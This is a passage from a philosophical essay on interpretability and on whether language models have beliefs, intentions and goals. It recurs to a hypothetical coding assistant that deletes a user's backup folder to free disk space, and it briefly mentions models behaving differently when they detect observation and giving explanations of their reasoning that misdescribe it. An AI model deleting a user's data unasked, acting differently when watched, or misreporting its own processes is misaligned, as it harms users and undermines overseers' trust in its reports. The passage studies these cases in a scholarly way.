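Those features might have had no effect on what the model wrote, so Lindsey and colleagues intervened on them. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", but the line no longer rhymed. They repeated the experiment on 25 poems, and about 70% of the time the new line ended in the word whose feature they had added.

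The words before the rhyme are the best evidence that the model plans. With the added feature, the model wrote a line that led up to the new word, "green". If the feature had only made "green" more probable at every point, the word might have turned up anywhere, or at the end of a line about a rabbit. This supports "it chose the word in advance" as a description of the network's causal structure, but it doesn't settle whether such a choice resembles an intention.

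Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The two experiments therefore do not show that researchers can explain most of what a model does.

### Information that can reach words

The way the model added 36 and 59 affected its answer but not its explanation. Other information in a network affects both. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for patterns of activity that a model is ready to put into words.

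Gurnee and colleagues use a tool called the *Jacobian lens*. A Jacobian is a table in which each entry gives the rate at which one number changes with another. The lens measures the effect of activations on the model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts (Bownds 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the set of activation patterns that each tend to make the model more likely to produce a certain word, even if the model does not produce it this time.

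The phrase "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, including speech, memory and planning. Two neuroscientists who developed this theory, Dehaene and Naccache, discuss the research in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They explain that the J-space lies in a band of the model's intermediate layers. They also say that the research was still changing, partly in response to their questions, when they first discussed it with Anthropic.

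*A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, an online summary, gives the example that once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can find the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost what the summary calls its higher-order cognitive functions. Grammar, fluency and the recall of simple facts mostly did not depend on the J-space.

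Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to a difference in people. Someone planning a shopping trip can describe her plan, change it and draw conclusions from it, but she cannot do the same with the processes that keep her upright. Stich's grammatical rules, which guide a speaker who cannot reason with them, would belong with the processes that control posture.

The comparison is reasonable as far as it concerns what information is used for. But the lens selects patterns by their effect on later words, so we should expect the model to be able to report them. The discovery, if it holds up, is that the model also uses these patterns for reasoning and can do much else without them. The comparison also doesn't establish that anything is conscious. A notice board that every department of a firm can read makes information widely available too, but that gives us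 no reason to think the firm is conscious.

The J-space also doesn't explain why the model misdescribed its addition. A woman who thinks of France can report that she is thinking of France without knowing how "Paris" then came to mind. Similarly, a model might have access to the result of a process but not to the process itself.

### Searching for beliefs

A concept in the J-space is not by itself a belief. "France" could be active because the model believes Paris is the capital of France, because a user is planning a holiday, or because a character in a story is lying about where he was born. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that knowing the concept "war" is active is not enough to determine whether a system believes a war is happening or wants to start one.

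Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should try to close this gap. People mostly explain one another by *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as believing, wanting or suspecting that something is so. Chalmers thinks these attitudes will probably be central in explaining AI systems too. He proposes the goal of *thought logging*, a system that would record all of an AI system's relevant attitudes over time.

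A log would need entries for both standing beliefs and active judgements. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when she is asleep, but she may also be judging at a particular moment that France has won more medals than Australia. Chalmers suggests that a network's standing beliefs would be in its weights and its active judgements in its activations.

As *Still no lie detector for LLMs* points out, models sometimes make things up. Asking a model what it believes, though simpler, may therefore only produce a plausible answer, like the explanation of 36 + 59.

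Researchers therefore often use a *probe*, a small separate program that learns to classify a model's activations. To look for beliefs, they give the model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and record its activations. They then train the probe to separate the activations for true sentences from those for false ones, without showing it the sentences. If it also succeeds on new sentences, something in the activations goes with truth. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, list four conditions that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed in 2024 for counting such a thing as a belief:

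- *Accuracy*: the system's beliefs should generally be true, in areas where we would expect it to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: they should fit together. A system that believes a sentence should not also believe its negation.
- *Uniformity*: the same kind of internal state should represent truth in different subject areas.
- *Use*: the state should guide what the system does.

A successful probe on its own supports at most the first three, because the network may never use the information the probe finds, as in the last row of the addition table.

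Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported in 2023 that they could train a probe to tell true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that a probe trained on affirmative sentences did not generalize to sentences containing "not", so it had not learned to detect truth in general.

Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation. They found that truth involves two directions in the activations. One, **g**, works in the same way for all sentences, while the other, **p**, reverses when a sentence is negated. In a simplified form, let *v* be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let *q* be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activations that depends on truth is then

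$$\mathbf{a}=v(\mathbf{g}+q\,\mathbf{p})$$

A probe that has seen only affirmative sentences will learn the direction **g** + **p**. On a negated sentence, its score is

$$v(\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{p})\cdot(\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{p})=v\left(|\mathbf{g}|^2-|\mathbf{p}|^2\right)$$

If **p** is as strong as **g**, this is zero, and the probe does no better than chance. If **p** is stronger, the probe labels true sentences false. A probe that uses only **g** avoids the problem, and Bürger and colleagues found that **g** carried over to new topics.

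Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark also reported better results in 2024. In large enough models, they found a linear direction for truth that worked across different sets of sentences. Changing the activations along it made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is also some evidence for Use, though Friedman and Duede report that Simon Goldstein and Levinstein still consider that evidence unclear.

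The concepts researchers choose also affect what they find. A network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello seems to keep track of the board, which it has never seen. Researchers first looked for squares holding black or white pieces and needed a non-linear probe to find them. A linear probe worked once they looked for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. Similarly, a direction that seems to stand for truth might stand for "what experts think" or "what most people would say". All three usually agree, so a probe could succeed with any of them.

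### Believing and accepting

Friedman and Duede's main objection is that probes cannot distinguish believing a claim from merely accepting it. The philosopher Michael Bratman wrote in 1992 that to accept a claim is to treat it as a good enough basis for action, whether or not one believes it. For example, a barrister may accept in court that her client is innocent and argue consistently from this for weeks while privately doubting it.

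Acceptance can meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. What the barrister accepts may be true, must be fairly coherent, can concern any subject, and guides what she does. Acceptance and belief only come to differ when circumstances change. What a person accepts depends on what is at stake, so the barrister will stop assuming her client's innocence if he asks to look after her children. Her belief about his innocence should stay the same unless she gets new evidence.

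A probe trained to match activations with the labels "true" and "false" provides no information about this. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should begin with how models behave across a wide range of conversations, tasks and available tools, and use internal methods as part of that work. Their example from neuroscience concerns fish that find objects in the dark by producing an electric field. Researchers had been studying the brains of these fish with signals that covered the whole fish. After watching how the fish caught prey, the researchers tried narrower signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

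The objection applies to existing probes, but probably not to every possible probe. Researchers could show a model the same sentence with the same evidence while varying the consequences of being wrong. If the sentence's position along the truth direction moved with these stakes, that would suggest acceptance, whereas movement only with the evidence would suggest belief. Friedman and Duede allow for something like this when they say that designing suitable data is a research task in itself.

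Behavioural evidence has limits too. Two models might give the same answers throughout a test, one because it believes them and the other because it accepts them only for the length of the test. Friedman and Duede themselves note that a model may behave differently if it detects that someone is observing it. A researcher who doesn't know how the models work may find it hard to think of a question that would distinguish them.

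### One feature in many conversations

The evidence suggests that different events in which Claude represents largeness share a mechanism, which token identity alone does not imply. *How a LLM thinks* describes a feature that is active when text in any of several languages concerns large things, and that the model uses to produce the opposite of "small" in each language. Lindsey and colleagues also found that the features that add 6 and 9 were active again when the model was completing the date of a journal article, which it could work out by adding the volume number to a year. So within one model, a kind of content can correspond to a kind of activity, which is closer to type identity than to token identity.

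This type identity is local, because another model, even one with the same design, would normally represent largeness by a different direction. David Lewis gave a similar answer to Putnam in 1969, suggesting that pain could be one physical state in humans and another in other species. Local identities are more useful for language models than for brains, because millions of conversations can use exactly the same weights, while no two human brains have the same wiring.

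Strictly, the identity is also with a computational kind rather than a physical one, because a direction is a list of numbers, and chips of different designs can store the same numbers in different ways. Fodor and Lycan would accept this, since they expected mental kinds to match computational ones.

Davidson denied that any strict law connects mental kinds with physical kinds. Recurring features are not a counterexample, since he accepted rough generalisations with exceptions. He was also concerned with beliefs, desires and intentions, and a feature for largeness is none of these. But a network makes a strict law easier to imagine than a brain does. Once we fix the weights, the text and the random numbers, nothing outside the arithmetic affects the output unless a chip fails. Suppose researchers found a direction **d** and a threshold *c* such that, for every sentence *s*,

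$$\text{the model believes } s \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \mathbf{a}_s\cdot\mathbf{d}>c$$

where **a**ₛ is the model's activations for *s*.

Davidson could ask how researchers knew that the left-hand side was true. Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions of accuracy and coherence are close to his own standards of rationality. When the early probes failed on negated sentences, researchers concluded that the probes had not found beliefs, rather than that the models believed contradictions. They gave coherence priority over the measurement, and Davidson would expect them to do so again whenever a direction conflicted with a sensible interpretation of the model.

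This is a good description of what researchers did, but it doesn't show that a direction and the best interpretation of a model must always disagree in some cases. Physicists also reject a thermometer that disagrees with all the others, and there are still laws about temperature. If a direction agreed with the best interpretation for every sentence anyone tried, including new and difficult ones, it would be hard to deny that an exact correlation existed.

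Davidson would have a better reply in that case. He could accept a formula for one model's beliefs as a very good local generalisation and still deny that it was a strict psychophysical law. Strict laws have no exceptions, but the formula refers to one particular set of weights. It would stop being true if the developers trained the model for another day or a chip made an error.

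## Whether a network's outputs can be acts done for reasons

Suppose the user whose coding assistant deleted `old_backups` had asked for 20 gigabytes of free space. The assistant listed his folders by size and found that this one was the largest. After deleting it, the assistant checked that there was enough room. If a human technician had done the same, we would say that she deleted the backups to free space. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) uses "intentional action" for something an agent does for a reason. He points out that if people produced the outputs that language models produce, we would assume that they wanted to give cooperative answers, and he asks whether we should assume the same of the models.

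Tracing the features behind the command would not settle this, because researchers would still have to decide what a feature must do to count as part of a reason. Some philosophers think the right behaviour is enough for a system to have reasons. Others require particular internal states, or doubt that a computer program is the kind of thing that can have reasons.

### When the best explanation needs an agent

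List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives three conditions for free will:

- *Intentional agency*: the system acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

A system that met all three would also do things for reasons. To find out whether a system meets them, List asks whether our best explanations of its behaviour need to assume that it does. He takes this method from Dennett, but he can use it without holding that agency consists in being explicable in this way. A good explanation that treats the assistant as an agent may be evidence that it is one.

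List thinks that the second condition comes with the first. When political scientists explain why someone voted for a party, they assume that she could have voted for another and that she chose by comparing the parties in light of what she wanted. Someone who asks why an assistant deleted the backups instead of compressing them makes the same assumption. List counts possibilities at the level of the agent, so the assistant would still have options if an operator turned off random sampling or if its choices were predictable. List dislikes alcoholic drinks, so his friends know what he will order in a restaurant, but he still chooses it.

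List tests for causal control with the difference-making test he devised with Menzies. If the assistant had not had the goal of freeing space, it would not have deleted anything. Given the same goal in slightly different circumstances, such as a different random draw, it would still have freed some space, though perhaps by compressing the folder. The goal therefore makes a difference to whether the user gets his 20 gigabytes, but perhaps not to whether he loses his backups.

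A change in the assistant's output when the user's request changes is weak evidence that the assistant has a goal, because a search engine's output changes in the same way. Better evidence would be that the assistant tries another method when the first command fails, and stops once there is enough space.

List's test also has to exclude very simple systems. A chess computer compares its legal moves and picks the best by some measure, which sounds like choosing. List replies that we can describe it equally well without mentioning choice, as a device that maps each position to exactly one next position. He would ascribe free will to a system only if treating it as an agent explains its behaviour better than not treating it as one. He thinks an AI system may qualify if it is so complex that other explanations are infeasible in practice.

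The reply is not convincing, because we can describe the coding assistant in the same way, as a device that maps each stretch of text to a list of probabilities. In both cases, the short description doesn't let us predict what will happen next without running the program. If what matters is that such prediction is infeasible, strong chess programs should qualify too.

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes agency by seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. Each comes in degrees, and the paper draws no single line between agents and non-agents. On this view, a sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle has a little agency, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. A speck of dust that happens to follow the same path as the robot has none. A chess program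 can have some agency within a very small world.

Chai and Railton add that people mostly set the end goals of present AI agents, and the agents then form their own sub-goals and plans. This limits the assistant's autonomy but does not show that it lacks reasons. A removal man who carries a piano upstairs because the customer wants it there is acting for a good reason.

### Does autonomy bring responsibility?

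*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that List's conditions describe only *functional autonomy*, which a driverless car has if it can choose and adapt without a human intervening at the time. "Strong" free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of values. According to the paper, that ability requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride, and no present AI system has it. Moral responsibility requires sensitivity to norms as well.

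A practical objection in the critique is that if every sufficiently complex system is free, a company can say that its system, not the company, made a decision. But List explicitly separates free will from moral responsibility, which he thinks requires a capacity for moral thought. The excuse would also be a bad one even if the system were free, because a firm that hires and trains an employee can still be responsible when he freely lies to a customer.

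The choice of the term "free will" still matters. List introduces it partly through the distinction judges make between a planned crime and harm that a sleepwalker causes, so readers may well expect anything with free will to be responsible for what it does.

The critique also objects that List treats high-level descriptions as convenient summaries with no causal power, but this charge is hard to reconcile with his third condition. It cites experiments, too, in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they took the robots to be conscious. These experiments are evidence of how people use the term "free will", but people could be wrong about what free will requires.

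A better objection comes from the philosopher Robert Kane, who held that a free agent must be the ultimate source of its own ends. The developers shape the assistant's ends unusually directly, though people don't choose their own upbringing either. In any case, the critique allows that a system with functional autonomy can pursue fixed ends flexibly, and deleting a folder for a reason may require no more than that.

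### What does the assistant want?

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's 2025 paper "What Does ChatGPT Want?" approaches the question through *interpretationism*. On this view, a system has the desires that the best overall interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it. The interpreter does not have to find a desire inside the system.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first defend the idea that language models pass on what people have written, as photocopiers or printing presses do. On this view, even a new sentence may inherit its meaning from human texts. But models sometimes use a new name for a new thing, and such a name has no earlier use from which to inherit its reference. If the models had beliefs, desires and intentions, that would explain how the name refers.

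Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have such attitudes, and that it differs sharply from views that require consciousness or intelligence for them.

The word "overall" matters because a single conversation fits many interpretations. The assistant may have deleted the backups because it wanted to free space, to please the user or to finish quickly. If in other conversations it deletes files and reports success without checking whether there is now enough room, that would count against the idea that it wanted to free space. A desire to please the user would seem less likely if it checks carefully even when the user would never notice.

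A model may also answer the same question differently when users reword it, and then perhaps no set of beliefs fits its behaviour well. Levinstein and Herrmann think that whether a model has beliefs is largely an empirical question. Accurate beliefs about the world make it easier to find a route from Prague to Toronto, so training a system to solve such problems might produce beliefs even if nobody intended it to.

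Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, give the more detailed example of Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues created in 2023. Its inhabitants are *language agents*, programs that combine a language model with a memory and a way of planning. Each agent has a file that records its observations in English. The language model scores the entries for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which the agent can revise as things happen.

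One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met and invited every resident, asked what they would like to do, and worked the answers into its plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that little would connect these conversations without the goal. They conclude that interpretationists should accept that the agent wanted to hold a party.

Ned Block described the standard difficulty for such views in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up the next one. Nobody could build it, because the list would be far too long. But its conversation would be as easy to interpret as a person's, and most people would say that it didn't think. An interpretationist can accept that the machine has beliefs, or add a requirement about how a system produces its behaviour, which means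 examining the system's internal workings.

### Internal states that do the work

*Representationalists* hold that to want something is to have an internal state that represents it and has the right effects. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use three conditions that Fodor proposed in 1987. Beliefs must be states that can be true or false, and desires must be states that can be satisfied or unsatisfied. Both must have causal powers, and the ordinary generalisations about beliefs and desires must largely be true of them.

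The sentences in a Smallville agent's file seem to meet all three conditions. "There will be a party" can be true or false, its presence in the file affects what the agent does, and we can predict the agent's behaviour by reasoning about what it believes and wants. A coding assistant that keeps a to-do list in a file is similar.

However, a sentence in a file affects the agent only because a language model processes it. If a man writes "buy flowers" in his diary and later buys some, the diary helps to cause the purchase but has no desire for flowers. It has this effect because the man can read and is willing to do what he wrote. In the Smallville agent, the language model takes the man's place, so the same question arises about the network, just as it would about a little man in the head.

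In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) apply several theories of representation to the network itself. On these theories, a state represents a thing because it carries information about that thing, is caused by it, shares its structure as a map does, or has the function of standing for it. They argue that language models meet key conditions of each theory, but they are less sure that the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires also require.

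A system's mistakes can provide evidence about both. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness* (2026), researchers had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid towards a goal. They could roughly decode from its activations where the model represented itself and the goal. Its moves broadly fitted this internal map, and inaccuracies in the map accounted for many of its apparent failures. We explain a person's mistake in the same way when she walks in the wrong direction because she is wrong about where the station is.

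Some people who accept internal states would still not be satisfied. *Psychofunctionalists* let the science of human cognition determine what role a belief must play, so a system built very differently from us may have no beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also mention the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who thinks believing something partly consists in dispositions to have conscious experiences. On his view, a language agent without consciousness could be at most a borderline believer.

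### Intentions

An intention settles what to do, which beliefs and desires alone do not. Someone can want both to eat a slice of cake and to lose weight, but when she intends to eat the cake, she has settled the matter. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams explains how he looked for states in language models that play this role. He considers five marks of intention, relying heavily on Michael Bratman's work for the last two.

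One of his candidates is the "rabbit" feature from Claude's rhyme. The other is a *function vector*, a pattern of activity that corresponds to a task, such as finding opposites, whatever the input word. Eric Todd and colleagues found function vectors by giving models example pairs such as rich and poor, young and old, and big and small, followed by a new word such as "up", for which the models produce "down". When the researchers added the pattern for opposites while a model was processing the single word "common", the model produced "rare".

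| Mark | What it means in people | What Williams finds in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | An intention to put beer in the fridge aims to change the fridge, while a belief that there is beer in it aims to fit the facts | Some evidence, with qualifications |
| Distance in time | We can intend to click our fingers now or to retire in thirty years | Fairly strong evidence, over a limited range |
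| Abstraction | A dancer may intend an exact movement, while someone else intends only to get a well-paid job | Fairly strong evidence, over a limited range |
| Planning | An intention makes us look for means and rules out incompatible plans | Fairly strong evidence in the rhyme |
| Commitment | An intention settles what to do, and we do not reconsider it without a reason | The weakest resemblance |

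The qualifications about directive function concern a model's training. The heart has the function of pumping blood, not making a thumping noise, because pumping blood helped our ancestors to survive. Some philosophers think that an intention must similarly have the function of directing behaviour. But a network that has only learned to predict human texts has never had to produce its own text, so a state that makes it write a rhyme might be a side effect of learning to predict rhymes. This is less of a problem for a coding assistant whose developers also rewarded it for completing tasks.

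Evidence of planning now extends beyond Claude. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that some Qwen-3 models have a feature for a word such as "accountant" that makes them write "an" instead of "a" before it. This ability increased with model size. Maar et al. (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, changed the activations at the end of one line of verse and found that the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed. They found such planning in models with as few as a billion weights.

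Williams thinks commitment is the weakest point because features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, and both affected what came next. If the same model writes the poem several times, the poem may end on different words. A person can want to spend the same holiday week in both Denmark and Thailand, but something has gone wrong if she intends to do both.

The comparison may be unfair, because a person who is still deciding also has several possibilities in mind. The features at the end of the first line might correspond to that stage, with the choice coming later. Williams accepts that researchers might still find a state that settles the matter.

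An assistant with tools can also write "I will delete `old_backups`" before deleting it. That sentence stays in the text the network processes, so it can guide later steps even if no single feature commits the assistant to anything. But for the sentence to work as a commitment, the assistant would have to keep to it unless it had a reason to change course. The grid results give some reason to doubt that it would, since irrelevant objects that looked like goals influenced the model's route.

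Williams concludes that some states of language models resemble intentions in many respects but differ in important ones, and that there may be no clear yes or no answer to whether the models have intentions. In a paper on AI art listed on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, he, Nina Rajcic and others argue that all three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for being an artist may arise in at least some generative models. This seems compatible with his mixed conclusion, because artists often begin without having settled what they will make.

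### Reasons for a certain kind of being

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject the comparison with people more firmly in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that an output has literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. If so, the assistant's report "I have deleted the folder" is not literally true, even though the folder is gone.

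Finding features that a model uses to plan a rhyme would not refute them, because planning to produce a word is different from intending to tell someone something. But an output could also get its meaning from people. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that the meaning comes from the designers' intentions. A parking ticket from a machine is meaningful in this way, although the machine meant nothing by it. So an output's meaning is poor evidence that producing it was the model's own act.

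Hornsby's line between real and "as if" beliefs suggests a more general restriction, that only rational beings who can also feel have reasons. She drew the line with thermostats and word processors in mind, so applying it to a language model extends her view. More of our psychological vocabulary seems to fit the assistant than a word processor, since we can say that the assistant noticed which folder was largest and tried to delete it. But it is far from clear that it could enjoy its work or dread losing the files. If the restriction holds and the assistant cannot feel, then it freed space for a reason only in an "as if" sense.

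It is hard to say why feeling should matter. People do many things for reasons, such as paying a gas bill, without any particular feeling. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that we could plausibly know that visiting aliens had beliefs and desires while being unsure whether they were conscious. A follower of Hornsby might answer that a gas bill gives someone a reason to pay because she cares about being warm, and that nothing matters to the assistant. This plausibly explains why people pay bills, but to exclude the assistant, the follower would have to show that a goal that guides behaviour cannot supply a reason unless someone feels something about it.

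Davidson placed a different restriction on reasons, even though he was an interpretationist. In "Turing's Test" (1990), he objected to Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine can think by seeing whether it can pass for a person in a typed conversation. He argued that the questioner sees only words, so she cannot tell whether the machine connects them with anything. To interpret the machine, she would have to observe how its words relate to things she can perceive too. In a companion paper, "Representation and Interpretation", he argued that a description of the machine's program would not be enough either.

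Davidson believed that thoughts get their content when two creatures respond to the same thing and to each other. When a child says "dog" on seeing a fox and her father corrects her, she learns what "dog" applies to and that she can be wrong. A creature's history matters too. In 1987 he imagined that lightning turned a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. He said the copy would not mean anything by its words, because it had never learned them.

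Davidson died in 2003, so applying his view to present systems requires some guesswork. A chatbot with no tools has learned "dog" only from texts, though people who had seen dogs wrote many of them. The coding assistant is in a better position with the folder `old_backups`. Both it and the user can open the folder, the assistant's commands change its contents, and the user can say "No, not that one". Because they have access to the same files, the assistant can be wrong about them and find out that it was.

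Davidson would probably not have accepted this as enough, because he thought that having any belief requires having many related ones. To understand what a backup is, one has to know something about why people keep copies and what they would lose without them. If the assistant has no thoughts about holidays or photographs, it is doubtful that it has any about the backups.

### The explanation people are owed

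Someone refused a loan may want to know why without caring whether the bank's network is an agent. In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued, in "Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making", that we expect too much of automated systems because we overestimate how transparent people are. When an official justifies a decision, we accept her reasons without asking about her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think that automated decisions need the same kind of justification, and they prefer explanations like those we give from the intentional stance to explanations of a system's internal workings.

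People's reasons for acting are less obvious than they seem. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair on the far right. When asked why, the shoppers cited the stockings' quality and did not mention their position.

List has since made a similar case for explanations in terms of beliefs and goals. He distinguishes a user's question, "Why did it make this decision?", from a developer's question about how the model works. A user's question is usually contrastive, as when someone asks why a self-driving car drove through a junction instead of stopping. List thinks a low-level account of the algorithm may answer such a question badly, and he sees this as a reason to design systems whose behaviour we can explain by stable goals and beliefs.

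Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard in "Algorithmic and human decision making" (2022). They argued that in two kinds of situation we should demand more transparency from algorithms than from people, and they applied this to automated transport. A self-driving car that fails to stop shows why one might agree. "It took the road to be clear" may be a correct explanation, but an engineer cannot tell from it whether the error will happen again. If a sticker on the road sign caused the error, every car with the same software may make it. Human drivers can misread signs too, but we have long experience of how people go wrong, and one driver's mistake does not mean that every other driver would make it.

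A double standard is also easier to defend when the stricter standard is easy to apply. A bank can have a network judge the same application thousands of times from the same state, changing only the postcode, but it cannot put a clerk back in the state she was in on Monday to repeat the test with her. If changing only the postcode turns a refusal into an acceptance, "your income was too low" was at best part of the explanation.

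Zerilli and colleagues can accept such tests, because they do not require the bank to give the applicant a diagram of the network. The bank could still explain its decision by citing her income and debts, but someone would first have to check that these made the difference. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 shows why this check is needed, since the account was sensible but described a method the model had not used.

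The applicant's claim to an explanation does not depend on whether the network has reasons of its own. The bank chose to use the network to make lending decisions, so the bank has to justify the refusal. If the network turned out to be an agent, the bank would be like a manager whose clerk had refused the applicant a loan. The manager could not adequately explain the refusal by saying that the clerk decided.

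## Tests that set intentional against mechanistic explanations of AI behaviour

A bank can test competing explanations of its network's decision on a loan application by resubmitting the application with only the postcode changed. Researchers have designed more general tests of whether a goal explains a system's behaviour better than a rule linking its inputs to its outputs.

### Agents and devices

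*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns two of Dennett's stances into rival hypotheses, that a system is a *device* or that it is an *agent*. We describe a device with a rule that directly gives its response to each input, such as "if the room is below 20 degrees, switch on the heating". We describe an agent by what it is trying to achieve, and work out its responses from that. An observer who sees only the system's inputs and outputs then works out how probable they are under each hypothesis.

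Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, combines these figures with how probable the hypotheses were beforehand. If *B* is the observed behaviour,

$$P(\text{agent}\mid B)=\frac{P(B\mid\text{agent})\,P(\text{agent})}{P(B\mid\text{agent})\,P(\text{agent})+P(B\mid\text{device})\,P(\text{device})}$$

Take an invented case, in which a robot vacuum cleaner crosses a room to its charger. Suppose the two hypotheses start out equally probable. The goal of reaching the charger gave this path a probability of 0.02, and a rule about turning at obstacles gave it 0.005. The probability that the robot is an agent is then

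$$\frac{0.02\times0.5}{0.02\times0.5+0.005\times0.5}=0.8$$

An observer who started by giving the agent hypothesis a 10% probability would end at 31%. Orseau and colleagues accept this consequence and call the result a subjective probability because it depends on the observer's prior beliefs.

In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypothesis covered every rule that chose a move from the triangle's last move and what was in front of it, including about 280 trillion deterministic ones. The agent hypothesis covered four goals, one for each balloon, and allowed for mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypothesis made its path about 940 times as probable as the device hypothesis did. The agent hypothesis also scored higher when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the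 36 it needed. The device hypothesis scored higher when the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls.

These verdicts depend on which agents and devices the test considers. In one run the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. The device hypothesis predicted this better than the hypothesis of an agent with a fixed goal, but much worse than that of an agent that could switch goals. One could also say that the wall-follower wanted to avoid walls, but the test did not consider this because it was not one of the four goals. When the triangle moved at random, the test gave a 92% probability that it was a device, although neither hypothesis predicted its moves well.

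The test compares ways of predicting a system's behaviour, not kinds of machinery. One of the networks in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can play at a high level just by reacting to the position, without searching ahead. This network is a device in the ordinary sense, but a list of its weights is far longer than "it wants to win". Orseau and colleagues point out that any agent can be redescribed as a device whose input-output rule includes a planner. If the agent hypothesis wins, some input-output rule is still true of the system, but attributing a goal to it is a more compact way to predict what it does.

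### How strongly behaviour points to a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a score for how far a goal helps to predict behaviour. It uses the example of a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at one end or the other, that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time.

Someone who thinks the mouse moves at random will give each direction a probability of one half. Someone who thinks it wants the cheese, but is not very reliable, can give the cheese's direction 0.8. The score is the second person's average advantage, measured in logarithms of probability:

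$$(0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2)-\ln0.5\approx-0.50+0.69=0.19$$

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions, and one that moved at random would score 0. MacDermott and colleagues don't want to assume that only perfect agents have goals, so for each level of success the mouse could have, they predict the most random behaviour that would achieve it.

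A high score means that the behaviour would be unlikely to occur by accident. It does not mean that the mouse wants the cheese, since a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. Nor does it show that anything inside the mouse represents cheese. The score also depends on the choice of outcome. If the outcome is the system's own actions, anyone can invent a goal that rewards exactly those actions, so every deterministic system gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. For the coding assistant, a better outcome would be the amount of free space on the user's disk.

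A low score is also hard to interpret, because the researchers may have measured the wrong outcome or the goal may be too easy. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged a target region from one square to four and computed the best possible behaviour for each size. The scores fell as the target grew because more kinds of behaviour would succeed by accident.

A system may also fail at something it is trying to do because it lacks the ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore estimates a model's abilities from parts of a task, then assesses how fully the model uses them on the whole task. A model that could improve an estimate by measuring repeatedly, but measures only once, would score low on goal-directedness despite its high ability.

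Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such score is objective. A mouse that runs down a corridor to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and each goal predicts the same run. They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. They also describe two mice that watch each other while competing for the cheese. Because each mouse's best move depends on the other's, the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

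The problem of the competing mice is serious in practice because AI agents often work with people and with one another. The other objection is weaker than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest. Replacing the cheese with bread would distinguish two of the three goals, and further changes could distinguish finer ones. A score is always relative to the goals someone has thought of, but once those goals are set, the score is not a matter of choice, just as a train's speed relative to the platform is not up to its passengers. This fits Dennett's view in "Real Patterns" that we choose which pattern to look for but not whether it is there.

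Looking inside the system can help to explain its failures. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model that had to find its way across a grid. They report that, on average, 58% of the model's wrong moves were correct according to the map decoded from its activations. A score based on behaviour alone would count those moves as evidence against the model having the goal.

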